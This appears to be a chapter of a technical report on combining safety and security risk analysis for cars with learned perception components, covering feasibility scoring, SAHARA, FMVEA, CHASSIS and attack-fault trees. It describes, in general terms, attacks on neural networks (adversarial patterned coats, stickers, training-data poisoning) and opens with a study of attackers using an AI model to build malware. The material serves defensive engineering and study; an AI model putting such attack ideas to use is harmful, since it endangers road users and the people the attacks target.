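AI assistance could lower the scores even when nothing is published. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, examined 832 accounts that the AI company Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Each account's risk score combines the attacker's profile, the model's contribution to the harm and the impact. The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. Technical skill correlated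 only weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28), and 69% of the accounts used the model to develop attack tools, mostly malware. The expertise factor may therefore be a weaker indicator of what an attacker can do than it used to be.

These figures come from Anthropic's study of its own customers, which covered only accounts with enough detail to analyse, and Anthropic acknowledges that better detection may have contributed to the rise. The study's score measures how concerning the misuse was and does not predict whether an attack would succeed. The accounts were also involved in ordinary cyber operations such as stealing data, not in designing patterns to fool cameras, so the study gives no basis for subtracting a fixed number of points from the coat's score. The security team can still test how AI assistance would affect that score. If it let a proficient attacker do the specialist's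 work within a month, the total would fall from 28 to 12 and the rating would change from very low to high.

### Attack vectors and CVSS

The two other approaches in the standard are quicker but fit physical attacks badly. The attack-vector approach looks only at how the attacker reaches the target: over a network is high, from an adjacent network medium, locally low, and physically very low. The other approach uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used scale for software vulnerabilities. It calculates exploitability as

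E = 8.22 · V · C · P · U

where V stands for the attack vector, C for the complexity of the attack, P for the privileges the attacker needs, and U for whether a user has to do something. For a physical attack V is 0.20, and the other three together cannot exceed 0.77 · 0.85 · 0.85, or about 0.556. E is then at most 0.91, and anything up to 1.05 counts as very low. As Breier and Hou point out, every physical attack gets the same rating under both approaches, whether the target is an open debug port or a well-protected chip.

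The coat fits none of the categories because its wearer never touches the car or connects to its network. An analyst who chooses "physical" as the nearest category will give both the specialist and the follower a very low rating, while one who chooses "adjacent" because the attacker is nearby can get an E as high as 2.84. CVSS remains useful for software flaws such as a fault in the update service, and makers of medical devices also rate exploitability instead of probability. For perception attacks, the five-factor score is better because analysts can challenge its assumptions one by one.

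### Combining feasibility with safety severity

The standard's example matrix for combining feasibility with impact gives a severe impact a risk of 2 when feasibility is very low and 5, the maximum, when it is high. Hitting a pedestrian is severe, so the coat's risk is 2 for the specialist and 5 for the follower. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020), which predates the final standard, includes examples that rate a major safety impact with high feasibility at 4 and a moderate impact with medium feasibility at 2.

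Companies can calculate risk with a formula instead of the matrix. Kühr and colleagues number the impact and feasibility ratings from 1 to 4, and their results fit 5 · impact · feasibility / 16, rounded and never below 1. For a severe impact with very low feasibility, this gives 20/16, which rounds to a risk of 1, while the matrix gives 2. The difference could decide whether a company treats or accepts a possibly fatal attack, so engineers should check how their formula rates this combination before adopting it.

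The standard's risk value also doesn't account for whether the driver can prevent the harm. EVITA and Laitinen's TARA+ both add this controllability to the safety risk, and EVITA keeps separate values for safety, financial, operational and privacy risks. In Abouelnaga and Jakobs's example, attackers broadcast false speed limits, which could cause light or moderate injuries in several vehicles that drivers could reasonably control. On a scale from R0 to R7+, the safety risk was R1 at an attack feasibility of 1, R2 at 2 and R5 at 5. SAHARA, which adds threats to a HARA, has its own threat scale, so a rating from one method means little in another.

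Whichever method the team chooses, the feasibility rating should not change the ASIL for accidental causes. The example car's missed pedestrian stays at ASIL B even if the coat is almost impossible to make, because glare and gaps in the training data can still cause the miss. A very low rating can justify spending less on defences against the coat, as long as the hazard entry records the assumption that no published pattern works on this network.

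## Combined worksheets and diagrams including SAHARA, FMVEA and CHASSIS

In the car example, the missed pedestrian has an ASIL from the HARA, and the coat that could cause the miss has a feasibility rating from the TARA. These ratings are usually in separate documents, and the safety team may never read the security team's. Between 2012 and 2015, researchers published several methods that put accidental and deliberate causes side by side. SAHARA and FMVEA use worksheets with one line per cause, while CHASSIS uses diagrams that both teams draw together.

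### SAHARA: scoring threats after a HARA

*SAHARA* (Macher, Sporer and colleagues, 2015), short for security-aware hazard analysis and risk assessment, combines the HARA of ISO 26262 with STRIDE, a list of threat types from Microsoft. Analysts start from a finished HARA and a model of the system that shows where an attacker could get in.

Each letter of STRIDE stands for a type of threat, and each type violates one security property:

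| Category | Property violated | Example in the car |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | A hidden device sends "pedestrian ahead" in the camera network's name |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone changes the weights in the car's memory |
| Repudiation | Traceability of actions | A mechanic loads altered weights and deletes the record |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A thief copies the weights |
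| Denial of service | Availability | Someone floods the data link, so detections arrive late |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A tool that may only read fault codes gains permission to write weights |

Abouelnaga and Jakobs stress that STRIDE only sorts threats and does not model a system or an attacker. Analysts go through the elements of a design diagram and ask which STRIDE categories apply to each. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) explains that STRIDE comes with a table linking types of element to categories. For example, stored data can be tampered with but not spoofed.

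The patterned coat fits the categories badly because it changes nothing inside the car and hides a person instead of impersonating one. *Automating Vehicle SOA Threat Analysis using a Model-Based Methodology* (Dantas, Barner and colleagues, 2022) handles such attacks by treating cameras and lidar as public interfaces through which an outsider can spoof the system. Calling the coat spoofing or tampering makes little practical difference as long as the diagram includes the scene in front of the lens. If the diagram starts at the camera's cable, analysts will not consider the coat.

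The analysts then score each threat on three scales:

- Required resources (R) run from 0, for everyday objects, to 3, for advanced tools.
- Required know-how (K) runs from 0, for no prior knowledge, to 2, for detailed knowledge of the system.
- Threat criticality (T) runs from 0, for no impact, to 3, for a possible danger to life.

A matrix turns the scores into a security level (SecL) from 0 to 4, which helps the engineers decide how many countermeasures the threat needs. In nearly every cell, the matrix gives the same result as

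SecL = T + 2 − R − K

with results below 0 raised to 0 and results above 4 lowered to 4. If T is 0, the level is always 0. A threat enters the safety analysis when T is greater than 2, whatever its security level.

Scored this way, three threats to the example car might look like this:

| Threat | R | K | T | SecL | Enters the safety analysis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coat that a specialist designs from scratch | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Yes |
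| Coat printed from a published pattern | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| Theft of the weights | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | No |

Because the cut-off depends only on T, the safety team learns of the specialist's coat even though the attack is difficult. If someone later publishes the pattern, the security level rises from 1 to 4, but the safety team will already have the entry.

The cut-off can miss threats that cause harm indirectly, as the third line shows. Stealing the weights does not endanger anyone directly, so T stays at 2, but the thief can use them to design the coat. The cut-off also depends on the judgement of whoever fills in T. If a security analyst treats late detections as reduced service and enters 2, the threat never reaches the safety engineers, who know how late the car can brake. Both teams should therefore agree on T before applying the cut-off.

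SAHARA's three scores also don't measure how many cars an attack could reach. *strideSEA* (2025) mentions a later extension that ranks the threats with an adapted version of DREAD, a scoring scheme that includes the number of affected users.

Another way to connect the two analyses is to start from the hazards and look for threats that could cause them. Dantas and colleagues did this for a model of Apollo, an open-source driving system. Their safety analysis covered four hazards and 21 scenarios that could lead to them. In one scenario, the planning software sends an erroneous trajectory and the car brakes too weakly to avoid a collision. They rated the hazard S3 for severity, E4 for exposure and C3 for controllability, which gives ASIL D. An erroneous message indicates a loss of integrity, and a missing message indicates a loss of availability. The analyst then uses STRIDE to identify how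 an attacker could cause either loss.

Their software found 246 attack paths this way, including some the researchers had not seen in earlier publications. These paths exist in a model, and nobody has shown that all of them would work on a car. Dantas and colleagues also note that a safety analysis cannot identify confidentiality concerns, because losing confidentiality does not cause safety damage. This approach would therefore miss the stolen weights too.

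### FMVEA: threat modes beside failure modes

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from components instead of hazards. Engineers list the parts of a system and the ways each could fail, called failure modes. A radar's failure modes, for example, include reporting nothing and reporting a wrong distance. For each mode, engineers record its effect on the system, the severity of that effect, the possible causes and how probable the failure is, and then calculate a number for ranking the risks.

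FMVEA adds vulnerabilities to the name and deliberate actions to the table. A threat mode is a way in which someone could make a component misbehave, and analysts use STRIDE to find such modes. In the causes column, they can enter a vulnerability and a threat agent, meaning the kind of person who might exploit it. Chockalingam, Hadžiosmanović and colleagues (2017), in *Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods*, give the calculation:

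attack probability = (motivation + capabilities) + (reachability + unusualness)

risk = severity × probability

The first pair of ratings describes the attacker and the second pair describes how exposed the system is. For the example car, suppose each rating runs from 1 to 3, where 3 favours the attacker, and severity runs from 1 to 4. The two entries below concern the same component:

| Field | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause |
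|---|---|---|
| Component | Camera network | Camera network |
| Mode | Reports no pedestrian | Reports no pedestrian |
| Effect | Car does not brake | Car does not brake |
| Severity | 4 | 4 |
| Cause | Too few wheelchair users in the training images | Brittleness, exploited by someone with a patterned coat |
| Probability rating | 6 | 1 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 8 |
| Risk | 24 | 32 |

The shared table makes it obvious that both causes lead to the same effect. Comparing 24 with 32 is much less useful, because the 6 could come from measured miss rates, while the 8 is a sum of four opinions, which is not a probability. A highly motivated expert (3 + 3) who wants to attack a rare, almost unreachable system (1 + 1) also scores 8, although the attack may be impossible. Multiplying the four ratings would at least separate the two cases, giving 9 for the expert and 12 for the coat.

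Lisova, Šljivo and Čaušević point out in *Safety and Security Co-Analyses* that FMVEA also considers only single causes of an effect. Ghost braking in the example car requires both the network and the radar to respond. Each line of the worksheet lists a harmless effect, so it never shows that the photograph on a metal board could deceive both at once.

For a learned component, analysts also have to decide how finely to divide the worksheet lines. A single line for pedestrians missed by the network would cover glare, wheelchairs, coats and a backdoor, which need different countermeasures, so one line per known weakness is more useful. To cover poisoning, the team also has to extend the component list to the training process, because the company that labels the images is not a component of the car.

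The method's main advantage, which Lisova and colleagues note, is that a team can reuse earlier results and repeat the analysis when someone identifies a new threat or vulnerability, though the results depend on an accurate model of the system. For example, if a tool for printing coats appears online, the team can change one rating in the table and see whether the coat moves up the ranking. Schmittner, Ma and colleagues, who developed FMVEA, recommend threat modelling in every phase of development. In the concept phase it leads to high-level requirements, and once components exist it helps testers decide where to try breaking in. They also keep the threats and failures in a knowledge base for later projects.

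### CHASSIS: drawing the misuse together

In CHASSIS (Combined Harm Assessment of Safety and Security for Information Systems), analysts draw diagrams in UML, a standard notation for describing software, rather than assigning scores. They begin with use cases, which show who uses the system and for what. One use case could be "Install new network weights", with the carmaker's server, the car and the driver as participants.

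They then add misuse cases, in which a faulty system or an attacker makes the use case go wrong. Sequence diagrams supply the detail. These diagrams show the participants side by side and the messages between them in order of time, so the workshop can ask at each message what a fault or an attacker could change. For a software update, the results might include:

| Step | A fault could | An attacker could | Requirement |
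|---|---|---|---|
| Server offers new weights | Offer weights for another car model | Offer an old, genuinely signed version with a known weakness | Check the model and the version number |
| Car downloads the file | Lose part of the file | Replace part of the file | Check the signature over the whole file |
| Car installs the weights | Lose power halfway | Cut the power on purpose | Keep the old version until the new one has started correctly |
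| Car reports the result | Lose the report | Block the report | Treat silence as a failed update |

This method reveals problems like the old but genuine version. That version would pass a signature check, but the flaw shows up when analysts draw the messages in order and ask whether someone could resend an earlier one.

In the last step, participants discuss conflicts between the safety and security measures. Suppose the safety engineers want to be able to restore the previous weights if the new ones perform badly. The version check would block this, so participants might allow it only with fresh approval from the carmaker. The output is a specification of safety and security requirements.

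Eclipse S-CORE's *Security Analysis Threat Models*, guidance from an open-source automotive software project, pairs sequence diagrams with STRIDE. Under this guidance, developers should protect every security-relevant message against all six STRIDE threat types. Participants in a CHASSIS workshop could go through the same list at each arrow in their sequence diagrams, so that the analysis depends less on what they happen to think of.

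CHASSIS diagrams take time to draw, and Lisova and colleagues mention this extra modelling work early in development. CHASSIS also produces no ranking. Chockalingam and colleagues classify it as a method for identifying risks, with no step for estimating their size, so the team needs another method to decide which requirements should get the most money.

A message from a learned component can be wrong even when it looks normal. If the network misses a pedestrian in a patterned coat, it still sends "no pedestrian" on time, from the right sender and in the right format. The diagram can help only if a workshop participant knows how such networks fail. The update sequence also begins with a finished file, so a workshop that draws only that sequence will not discuss who labelled the training images.

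### What the published comparisons cover

Chockalingam and colleagues compared seven integrated methods, including these three. They considered only methods that cover both unintentional and intentional threats and had been applied to at least one example involving a control system. They divided the methods by the order of the safety and security analyses. SAHARA is sequential because its security analysis follows a completed safety analysis. FMVEA and CHASSIS are non-sequential, so analysts can enter failures and threats in any order.

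The order of the analyses affects what a team has to redo. In SAHARA, the security analysts can use the safety goals from the start, but if a threat reveals a missing hazard, the whole team has to return to the HARA. In FMVEA, the analysts can add a line to the worksheet, but they have no agreed list of hazards to guide them unless they bring one.

All seven methods help analysts identify risks, and according to the survey, five also estimate how large the risks are. Only one, which its developers applied to a nuclear plant's emergency cooling, includes comparing the results with criteria for deciding what to do. A team using any of the other six can end up with a list of scored risks and no rule for when a risk is small enough to accept. The survey also found that none of the methods uses live information from the running system.

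Schmittner and colleagues made the most direct comparison in 2015, when they applied both FMVEA and CHASSIS to a system for updating car software over the air. Using the same system makes it easier to see how the methods differ in use, since analysts fill in a table for FMVEA and draw messages for CHASSIS. However, the comparison covers only one system, and the researchers had developed one of the two methods. A fair test of which method finds more problems would need several independent teams and a list of known problems to search for.

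Very little of this evidence concerns learned components. Apart from the update system, the survey lists applications of SAHARA to a battery management system, of FMVEA to a telematics unit, an engine test stand and a train control system, and of CHASSIS to a remotely operated air traffic control tower. It does not describe any of these systems as containing a learned component. The case for using the three methods on a camera network is therefore based on reasoning about how they work, which the filled-in lines above illustrate but do not test.

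### A joint HARA and TARA for perception networks

In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) ran a HARA and a TARA side by side for a learned component, a network that interprets camera images in a self-driving car at Level 3 or above on the industry's scale of automation. At Level 3 a driver may still have to take over, while a Level 4 car does not rely on one.

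Both procedures start from the same description of the system. The researchers went through both for five known limitations of neural networks: poor generalisation to new situations, high computing demands, a lack of explanations for decisions, implausible outputs and a lack of robustness to altered inputs. Some of their entries were:

| Limitation | Hazard in the HARA | Threat in the TARA | Attack feasibility and reason | Risk |
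|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Misses objects in unfamiliar conditions | Someone puts an unfamiliar object in the road | Medium: rare input | High |
| Efficiency | Responds too late to brake or steer | Flickering lights slow the network down | Medium: hard to exploit | Medium |
| Explainability | Failures stay hidden during operation | Someone causes errors that nobody can trace | Medium: traceability gap | Medium |
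| Plausibility | False obstacle causes a wrong manoeuvre | Someone places an object with an unrealistic shape | Low: detectable if monitored | Medium |
| Robustness | Crafted input causes a misclassification | Someone adds manipulated images to the training data | High: easy injection | High |
| Robustness | Crafted input causes a misclassification | Sticker on a vehicle makes the network see an empty road | Medium: needs physical proximity | High |

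The HARA rates controllability C3 for a late response, because the driver cannot override it in time, and C2 for a false obstacle, since the driver may regain control. With severity S3 and exposure E4, C3 gives ASIL D and C2 gives ASIL C, while late braking in the example car would stay at C1 and ASIL B. The C3 rating for crafted inputs rests on there being no fallback driver at Level 4 and above, so a Level 3 car would need a separate justification.

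Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement, without incident data or a check by several experts. Some of their reasons for the ratings are weak.

Whether poisoning is highly feasible depends on where the images come from. If a carmaker trains on a public collection that accepts uploads, an attacker might need a month (4 points on the attack-potential scale of ISO/SAE 21434), proficient skills (3) and an easy opportunity (1). The total of 8 gives high feasibility. If the carmaker records its own images, the attacker might have to get a job at the labelling company. With six months of work (17), proficient skills (3), confidential knowledge (7) and a moderate opportunity (4), the total is 31, which gives very low feasibility. Adding images is also easier than making the attack work. In the driving experiment by Shuai and colleagues, even the smaller poisoned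 share, 2.5% of the clips, was about 700 clips. "Easy injection" fits the first case but should not be the default for every carmaker.

"Rare input" is a reason from accident analysis, and it brings the exposure problem into a TARA, because an attacker who has found an object that the network misses can carry it to the road. The rating for implausible objects is low because a monitor could detect the attack, but the car may not have such a monitor, and Breier and Hou advise against lowering a rating before there is evidence of resistance.

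The joint tables also count some things twice. Crafted inputs appear as hazards in the HARA, where they need an exposure rating, and as threats in the TARA, where they get a feasibility rating. It would be cleaner to enter "fails to detect a vehicle" as the hazard and list the crafted input, such as a sticker, as one of its causes. A lack of explanations makes other faults harder to find, but it does not make a car crash, so it is not a hazard in the usual sense either.

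Pavlitska and colleagues conclude that the importance of a limitation depends on the point of view. For example, they consider implausible outputs a relatively minor safety problem but a greater security risk. Placing the results side by side makes such differences easy to see. However, a separate HARA and TARA could have produced the same entries, and no entry in one table visibly changes a rating in the other. They did not compare their results with those of teams working separately, so it is unclear whether joining the two procedures revealed anything that separate ones would have missed.

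The scope of the analysis also excluded an area where safety and security overlap. The researchers identified six assets and set aside three, including the training and update process, that they considered not directly affected by the network's limitations. Poisoning then appears as a threat to the network's behaviour, with dataset monitoring as the remedy. The tables have no obvious place to record who can change labels at a supplier, which is relevant to both safety and security audits.

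The battery study by Martin and colleagues, which used STPA-Sec, is a better example of what a joint analysis can add. The causes it lists for a wrong charging request include a design error in a temperature sensor, a manufacturer that fits too few sensors to save money, and a workshop that installs cheaper sensors and hacks the control system to accept them. Like the owner who tampers with a leased battery, the manufacturer and the workshop do not intend a fire, so separate analyses could overlook their actions.

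A joint table for perception networks could produce similar findings if analysts used each safety measure as a starting point for new threats. Pavlitska and colleagues set plausibility checks as a safety goal and list plausibility constraints as a security measure. Suppose the example car had a check that discards detections with an impossible human shape. Someone could then dress a pedestrian in a costume or give them a large cut-out to carry, so that the network detects the person correctly but the check discards the detection.

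## Attack-fault trees and attack-defence trees with learned components

Engineers use tree diagrams to show the combinations of causes that single worksheet lines miss. The top of the tree is an unwanted event, such as the car failing to brake for a pedestrian. The branches below it show the events that could cause it, down to the leaves, which are basic events that the engineers do not break down further.

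### Gates and their formulas

In a fault tree, the leaves are accidental failures, and gates connect them to the events above. The event above an AND gate occurs only if all the events below it occur. The event above an OR gate occurs if at least one of them does. For two independent leaves with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the formulas are

AND: p₁ · p₂

OR: p₁ + p₂ − p₁ · p₂

The subtraction keeps the OR formula from counting the cases where both events happen twice.

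All the probabilities for the example car in this section are invented. Suppose the camera network misses a pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters and the radar once in 1,000. The car brakes only when both detect something, so a miss by either one causes the hazard. The OR formula gives about 11 failures to brake in 10,000 encounters. If the engineers change the controller so that either sensor can trigger braking alone, the car fails to brake only when both miss. The gate becomes an AND gate, and the probability of failing to brake falls to 1 in 10 million. The calculations below assume this changed controller, although it would also brake for traffic cones.

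Attack trees, which Bruce Schneier introduced in 1999, have the attacker's goal at the top and the attacker's steps as leaves. The leaves can carry costs, required skills or feasibility ratings instead of probabilities. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) points out that OR gates also work differently in attack trees than in fault trees. Failures occur independently, so a fault tree combines their probabilities, but an attacker picks the best option, so an attack tree takes the maximum. If one attack works 20% of the time and another 10%, the fault-tree formula gives 28% and the attack-tree rule gives 20%. The 28% is correct only if the attacker can try both.

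An attack-fault tree combines accidental failures and attack steps in one diagram. An attack-defence tree adds countermeasures to an attack tree, along with possible attacks on those countermeasures. *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (2018) gives the example of a burglar whose cyberattack makes a security camera record the same image repeatedly.

### The missed pedestrian in numbers

Suppose that someone makes a coat with a pattern that hides its wearer from the camera network 40% of the time and a lining that hides the wearer from the radar half the time. The coat then defeats both sensors one time in five. If someone tries this once in 100,000 encounters, the attack-fault tree looks like this:

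- Car does not brake for a pedestrian (OR)
  - Both sensors miss by accident (AND)
    - Camera network misses: 1 in 10,000
    - Radar misses: 1 in 1,000
  - Coat defeats both sensors (AND)
    - Someone tries the attack: 1 in 100,000
    - The coat works on both sensors: 1 in 5

The accidental path gives 0.1 failures per million encounters and the attack path gives 2, for a total of about 2.1.

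The attack needs its own branch because one coat causes both sensors to miss, so the misses are not independent. If an analyst instead added the attack to each sensor's miss rate, the camera's rate would rise from 1 to 1.04 in 10,000 and the radar's from 1 to 1.005 in 1,000. Multiplying these rates would treat the two misses as coincidences and give about 0.105 failures per million, so the attack would wrongly seem to make almost no difference.

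Engineers can make the same mistake when they derive an attack tree from a fault tree. Kondeva, Cârlan and colleagues (2019), in *On Computer-Aided Techniques for Supporting Safety and Security Co-Engineering*, propose automating this step, using fault trees, hazard analyses and safety patterns (standard protective designs) as input. They note that existing guidelines recommend that safety and security teams exchange information but don't specify what or how. Automation would give the security team a starting point. However, if it turned each leaf of the example car's fault tree into a separate attacker goal, it would produce "blind the camera" and "blind the radar" but miss the coat that does both. Analysts should therefore look for single attacks that satisfy several leaves.

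### Adding a defence

Suppose the engineers add a thermal camera that can also trigger braking. It misses one pedestrian in ten, regardless of what the pedestrian is wearing or whether the other sensors miss. The accidental path falls to 0.01 failures per million and the coat's path to 0.2, for a total of 0.21.

Soltani, Diale and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees*, represent a defence as a separate leaf and add an inhibition gate, which stops an event from spreading up the tree while the defence works. The defence's own failures can appear below it in the tree. In the car's tree, the thermal camera would be the defence, and the inhibition gate would sit above both the accidental path and the coat.

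Such a tree is useful even without probabilities, because engineers can list its minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a group of leaves that together cause the top event, but would not if any one of them were removed. Before the change, the coat alone could cause the top event if it worked on both sensors. With the thermal camera, the coat has to coincide with a thermal miss, and an accidental failure needs three misses. In a small example by Soltani and colleagues, one defence removed three of the four minimal cut sets, while another only added a leaf to one of them.

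They also applied the method to a cloud-based ground station service that Ascentio Technologies, an Argentine aerospace company, provides to satellite operators. Their table lists 22 cut sets, six of them without an effective defence. One defence counters a software bug and also helps stop an attack, which supports analysing faults and attacks together. They highlight a cut set that mixes accidental and deliberate leaves, but the table lists one of its events as sufficient by itself, so the set is not minimal. They did not calculate probabilities for the service.

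### An attacker who sees the defence

Suppose the attacker can also hide a small device in the car beforehand that sends the braking controller false messages saying the road is clear. The device works one time in ten, with or without the thermal camera, because its messages bypass all the sensors. Without the camera, attackers prefer the coat, which works twice as often. The camera reduces the coat's success rate to one in fifty, so attackers who know this will switch to the device.

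| Situation | Accidental failures per million | Failures from attacks per million | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thermal camera | 0.1 | 2 | 2.1 |
| Thermal camera, attackers keep using the coat | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.21 |
| Thermal camera, attackers switch to the device | 0.01 | 1 | 1.01 |

The thermal camera reduces the total tenfold, to 0.21, if attackers do not react, and only by about half, to 1.01, if they do. The engineers cannot choose between these figures by studying the car, because the difference depends on what attackers know. Since anyone can buy the car and find the thermal camera, 1.01 is the safer assumption. Attackers could also counter the camera with a coat that hid body heat as well, which would bring the coat's path back towards 2 per million.

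Because the total is an average, it also does not show the risk to a targeted victim, who faces a one in ten chance that the car will not brake once the attack is under way.

Attackers may also see which components already have faults. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2024), in *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes*, shows how this helps them, using a system that stops if either of its two components fails. Each component has a fault with probability 0.5, and it fails only if it has a fault and the attacker spends 10 units attacking it. An attacker who has to decide before seeing the faults can spend 10 units for a 50% chance of success or 20 for a 75% chance. An attacker who sees the faults before deciding can attack one faulty component, if there is one, and so has a 75% chance of success while spending at most 10 units, or 7.5 on average.

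A Pareto front is the better measure here. It lists the strategies for which no alternative is at least as good on both cost and success and better on one. An analyst has to specify what the attacker knows at each decision, and the number of strategies grows quickly. Even this small system has 256 when the attacker sees the faults, because the attacker can choose any of four responses to each of four possible observations. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's algorithm avoids checking them one by one by converting the tree into a more compact decision diagram, and the paper demonstrates it on an oil pipeline.

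In the changed car without the thermal camera, an unlined patterned coat fools the camera 40% of the time, but the radar must also miss the wearer, so the attack works 4 times in 10,000 against a randomly chosen car. An attacker who waits for a car with its radar covered in snow succeeds 40% of the time, twice as often as with the lined coat and with less effort. A check that detects a blocked radar and warns the driver would therefore help against attacks as well as bad weather.

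### What the joint models can express

Kolb and colleagues searched the literature up to 2020 and compared 14 formal models that cover both safety and security. Seven combine fault trees and attack trees. None of the 14 introduced a new construct or metric for interactions between safety and security. Most published applications were small. The largest attack-fault tree had 24 gates, although larger case studies exist for safety and security separately.

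The survey distinguishes four relationships between safety and security: one can depend on the other, they can reinforce each other, they can conflict, or they can be independent. Only five of the models can express all four. Conflict is the hardest for trees to express. For example, a locked door keeps burglars out but traps people in a fire. An ordinary tree with only AND and OR gates cannot show that the same event prevents one kind of harm and causes another. Showing this requires a NOT gate or a model of the system's states.

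This limitation affects the thermal camera too. In the tree for missed pedestrians, an added sensor that can trigger braking can only lower the probability of the top event. The same sensor may also trigger braking for a warm exhaust pipe, but the tree does not include that failure. Engineers therefore also need a tree for ghost braking and have to recalculate both trees whenever they add a defence.

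### Tools that build and share the trees

A supplier may analyse the camera network while the carmaker analyses the whole car, so they need a common format for their trees. The Open Dependability Exchange (ODE) is a shared data model for safety and security information. SESAME, a European research project on robots, used it in its *Safety-Security Co-Engineering Framework* (2022). The project stored attack trees in the same structure as fault trees, so either kind of tree can contain leaves from the other.

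SESAME's worked example is a crop-spraying drone that could spray a person with pesticide. A ground station warns the drone about people in the field, and a learned person detector on board serves as a fallback. The project did not consider the detector reliable enough to use alone, because people are hard to distinguish among foliage. For the drone to spray someone by accident, the warning and the detector both have to fail. An attacker who blocks the radio link removes the warning and leaves only the detector, in the conditions where it performs worst. The analysis was qualitative, and the project had not yet applied it to the real drones.

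The ODE still could not represent an attack as a leaf. In *Integrating Attack-Fault Trees in the ODE Metamodel to Support Safety and Security* (2025), Grechi, de Oliveira and colleagues proposed an extension that treats an attack as a type of failure and lets analysts break it down into smaller steps. It also adds the threat and damage scenarios of ISO/SAE 21434. In their example, an automated vehicle brakes without reason and the car behind hits it. An OR gate connects a camera fault, a malicious update through a USB port and a malicious update over the network.

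They calculated no probabilities for this tree. They also left out the redundancy between the cameras and lidar, so in the tree as drawn, one blurred camera image is enough to cause the collision. The tree represents the camera's recognition system as a single fault leaf, and all its attacks go through software. It doesn't include an attack in which someone puts a misleading picture in front of the lens without tampering with the software.

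Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, describe SAFT-GT, a set of tools that builds attack-fault trees while a system is running. It works in these steps:

1. Record which software components exchange data and which libraries they use.
2. Search public databases for known vulnerabilities in those libraries.
3. Generate attack trees from the vulnerabilities and attach them to fault trees that safety experts have written by hand.
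4. Calculate the average time until the top event occurs.

Pekaric and colleagues tested it on a laboratory drone with 265 software dependencies. The tools found 77 relevant vulnerabilities and expanded a fault tree of 33 nodes into an attack-fault tree of 1,845. A full run took about 15 minutes, mostly spent searching for vulnerabilities and listing dependencies. This is fast enough to repeat after a software update, but too slow to run while a car is approaching a pedestrian. Some of the added nodes come from text searches that probably returned false matches.

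Seven researchers assessed the SAFT-GT approach in a two-hour workshop without using the tools themselves. Six rated it relevant or very relevant overall. One rated it applicable and six were neutral, though they answered that question before the presentation on combining the trees. One participant doubted the calculated figures because many successful attacks never reach a public record. That objection is even stronger for learned components. The patterned coat does not exploit a faulty library, so an automatic search of the vulnerability databases would miss it and an analyst would have to add it by hand, which SAFT-GT allows.

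### The leaf for a learned component

The camera network's rate of 1 in 10,000 is an average over a particular mix of encounters, so the leaf changes when the mix does. The averages can also conceal a natural dependence between the sensors. Suppose that heavy snow falls during 1% of encounters:

| Condition | Share of encounters | Camera network misses | Radar misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heavy snow | 99% | 0.002% | 0.05% |
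| Heavy snow | 1% | 0.8% | 5% |

The averages are still about 1 in 10,000 for the camera and 1 in 1,000 for the radar. But the correct calculation multiplies the miss rates within each condition k and then adds the results:

P(both miss) = Σ P(k) · P(camera misses | k) · P(radar misses | k)

The result is about 4 failures per million, which is forty times the estimate that assumed independence and twice the 2 per million from the coat. The earlier finding that attacks dominate therefore depended on the assumption that the sensors fail independently in ordinary use.

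Engineers can put such conditions into a tree as separate branches. They can also use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event has a table of probabilities for every combination of the events that influence it. Kolb and colleagues point out that fault trees and attack trees are special cases of Bayesian networks. The tables make dependence explicit, but engineers can fill them in only for conditions they have thought of. If a perception network fails to detect wheelchair users, for example, engineers won't add a condition for that weakness unless they know about it.

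An attack leaf has the further problem that a person decides whether it happens. Brooke and Paige, who adapted fault trees to security in 2003, wrote that "it is difficult to assign useful probabilities to the events", as *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) reports. SAFT-GT takes its values from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that someone will exploit a published vulnerability. It converts a score e into a rate per second:

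λ = −ln(1 − e) / (30 · 24 · 60 · 60)

A score of 5% gives an average of about 585 days until an attack. The score covers exploitation anywhere in the world, so it is a poor guide to when someone will attack a particular drone. The paper gives the score's time window as 12 months in one place and 30 days in another, which changes the rate about twelvefold.

The units matter too. The paper's example gives a damaged rotor a probability of 0.7, then uses the same 0.7 as a failure rate. If that rate is per second, like the attack rates, the rotor would fail after about 1.4 seconds on average and no attack would visibly change the result. In the car's tree, all the leaves have to refer to the same encounter.

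Pekaric and colleagues recommend using the calculated times only to compare configurations of the same system. This reduces the effect of an error that is the same for all configurations, but it does not help when a configuration changes the attacker's choice, as the thermal camera did.

Engineers can measure on a test track how often the coat defeats both sensors, as long as they repeat the tests after retraining the network. They cannot measure how often someone will try it, but they can calculate the attempt rate at which attacks would cause as many failures as accidents. If the accidental path occurs 0.1 times per million encounters and the coat works one time in five, that rate is one attempt in two million encounters. The team then has to judge only whether attempts are likely to be more frequent than that. If snow raises the accidental path to 4 per million, the threshold rises to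 one attempt in 50,000.

Another option is to keep the safety and security values separate. Kolb and colleagues describe attack tree bow-ties, which place causes on one side of a hazardous event and consequences on the other. Each cut set receives one likelihood level for safety and another for security. For the car with the thermal camera, the three accidental misses would have only a safety level. The coat would have a security level for the attack and a safety level for the thermal camera's miss, so a change in either would remain visible.

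## STPA-Sec for systems with machine-learning components

An attack-fault tree shows how failures and attacks combine, but it contains only those that someone has already thought of. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) helps engineers look for others. They describe the system as a set of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback, then work out when each command would be dangerous, even if no component has failed.

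*Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) extends STPA to security with STPA-Sec, which keeps the same steps and adds deliberate causes only in the last one.

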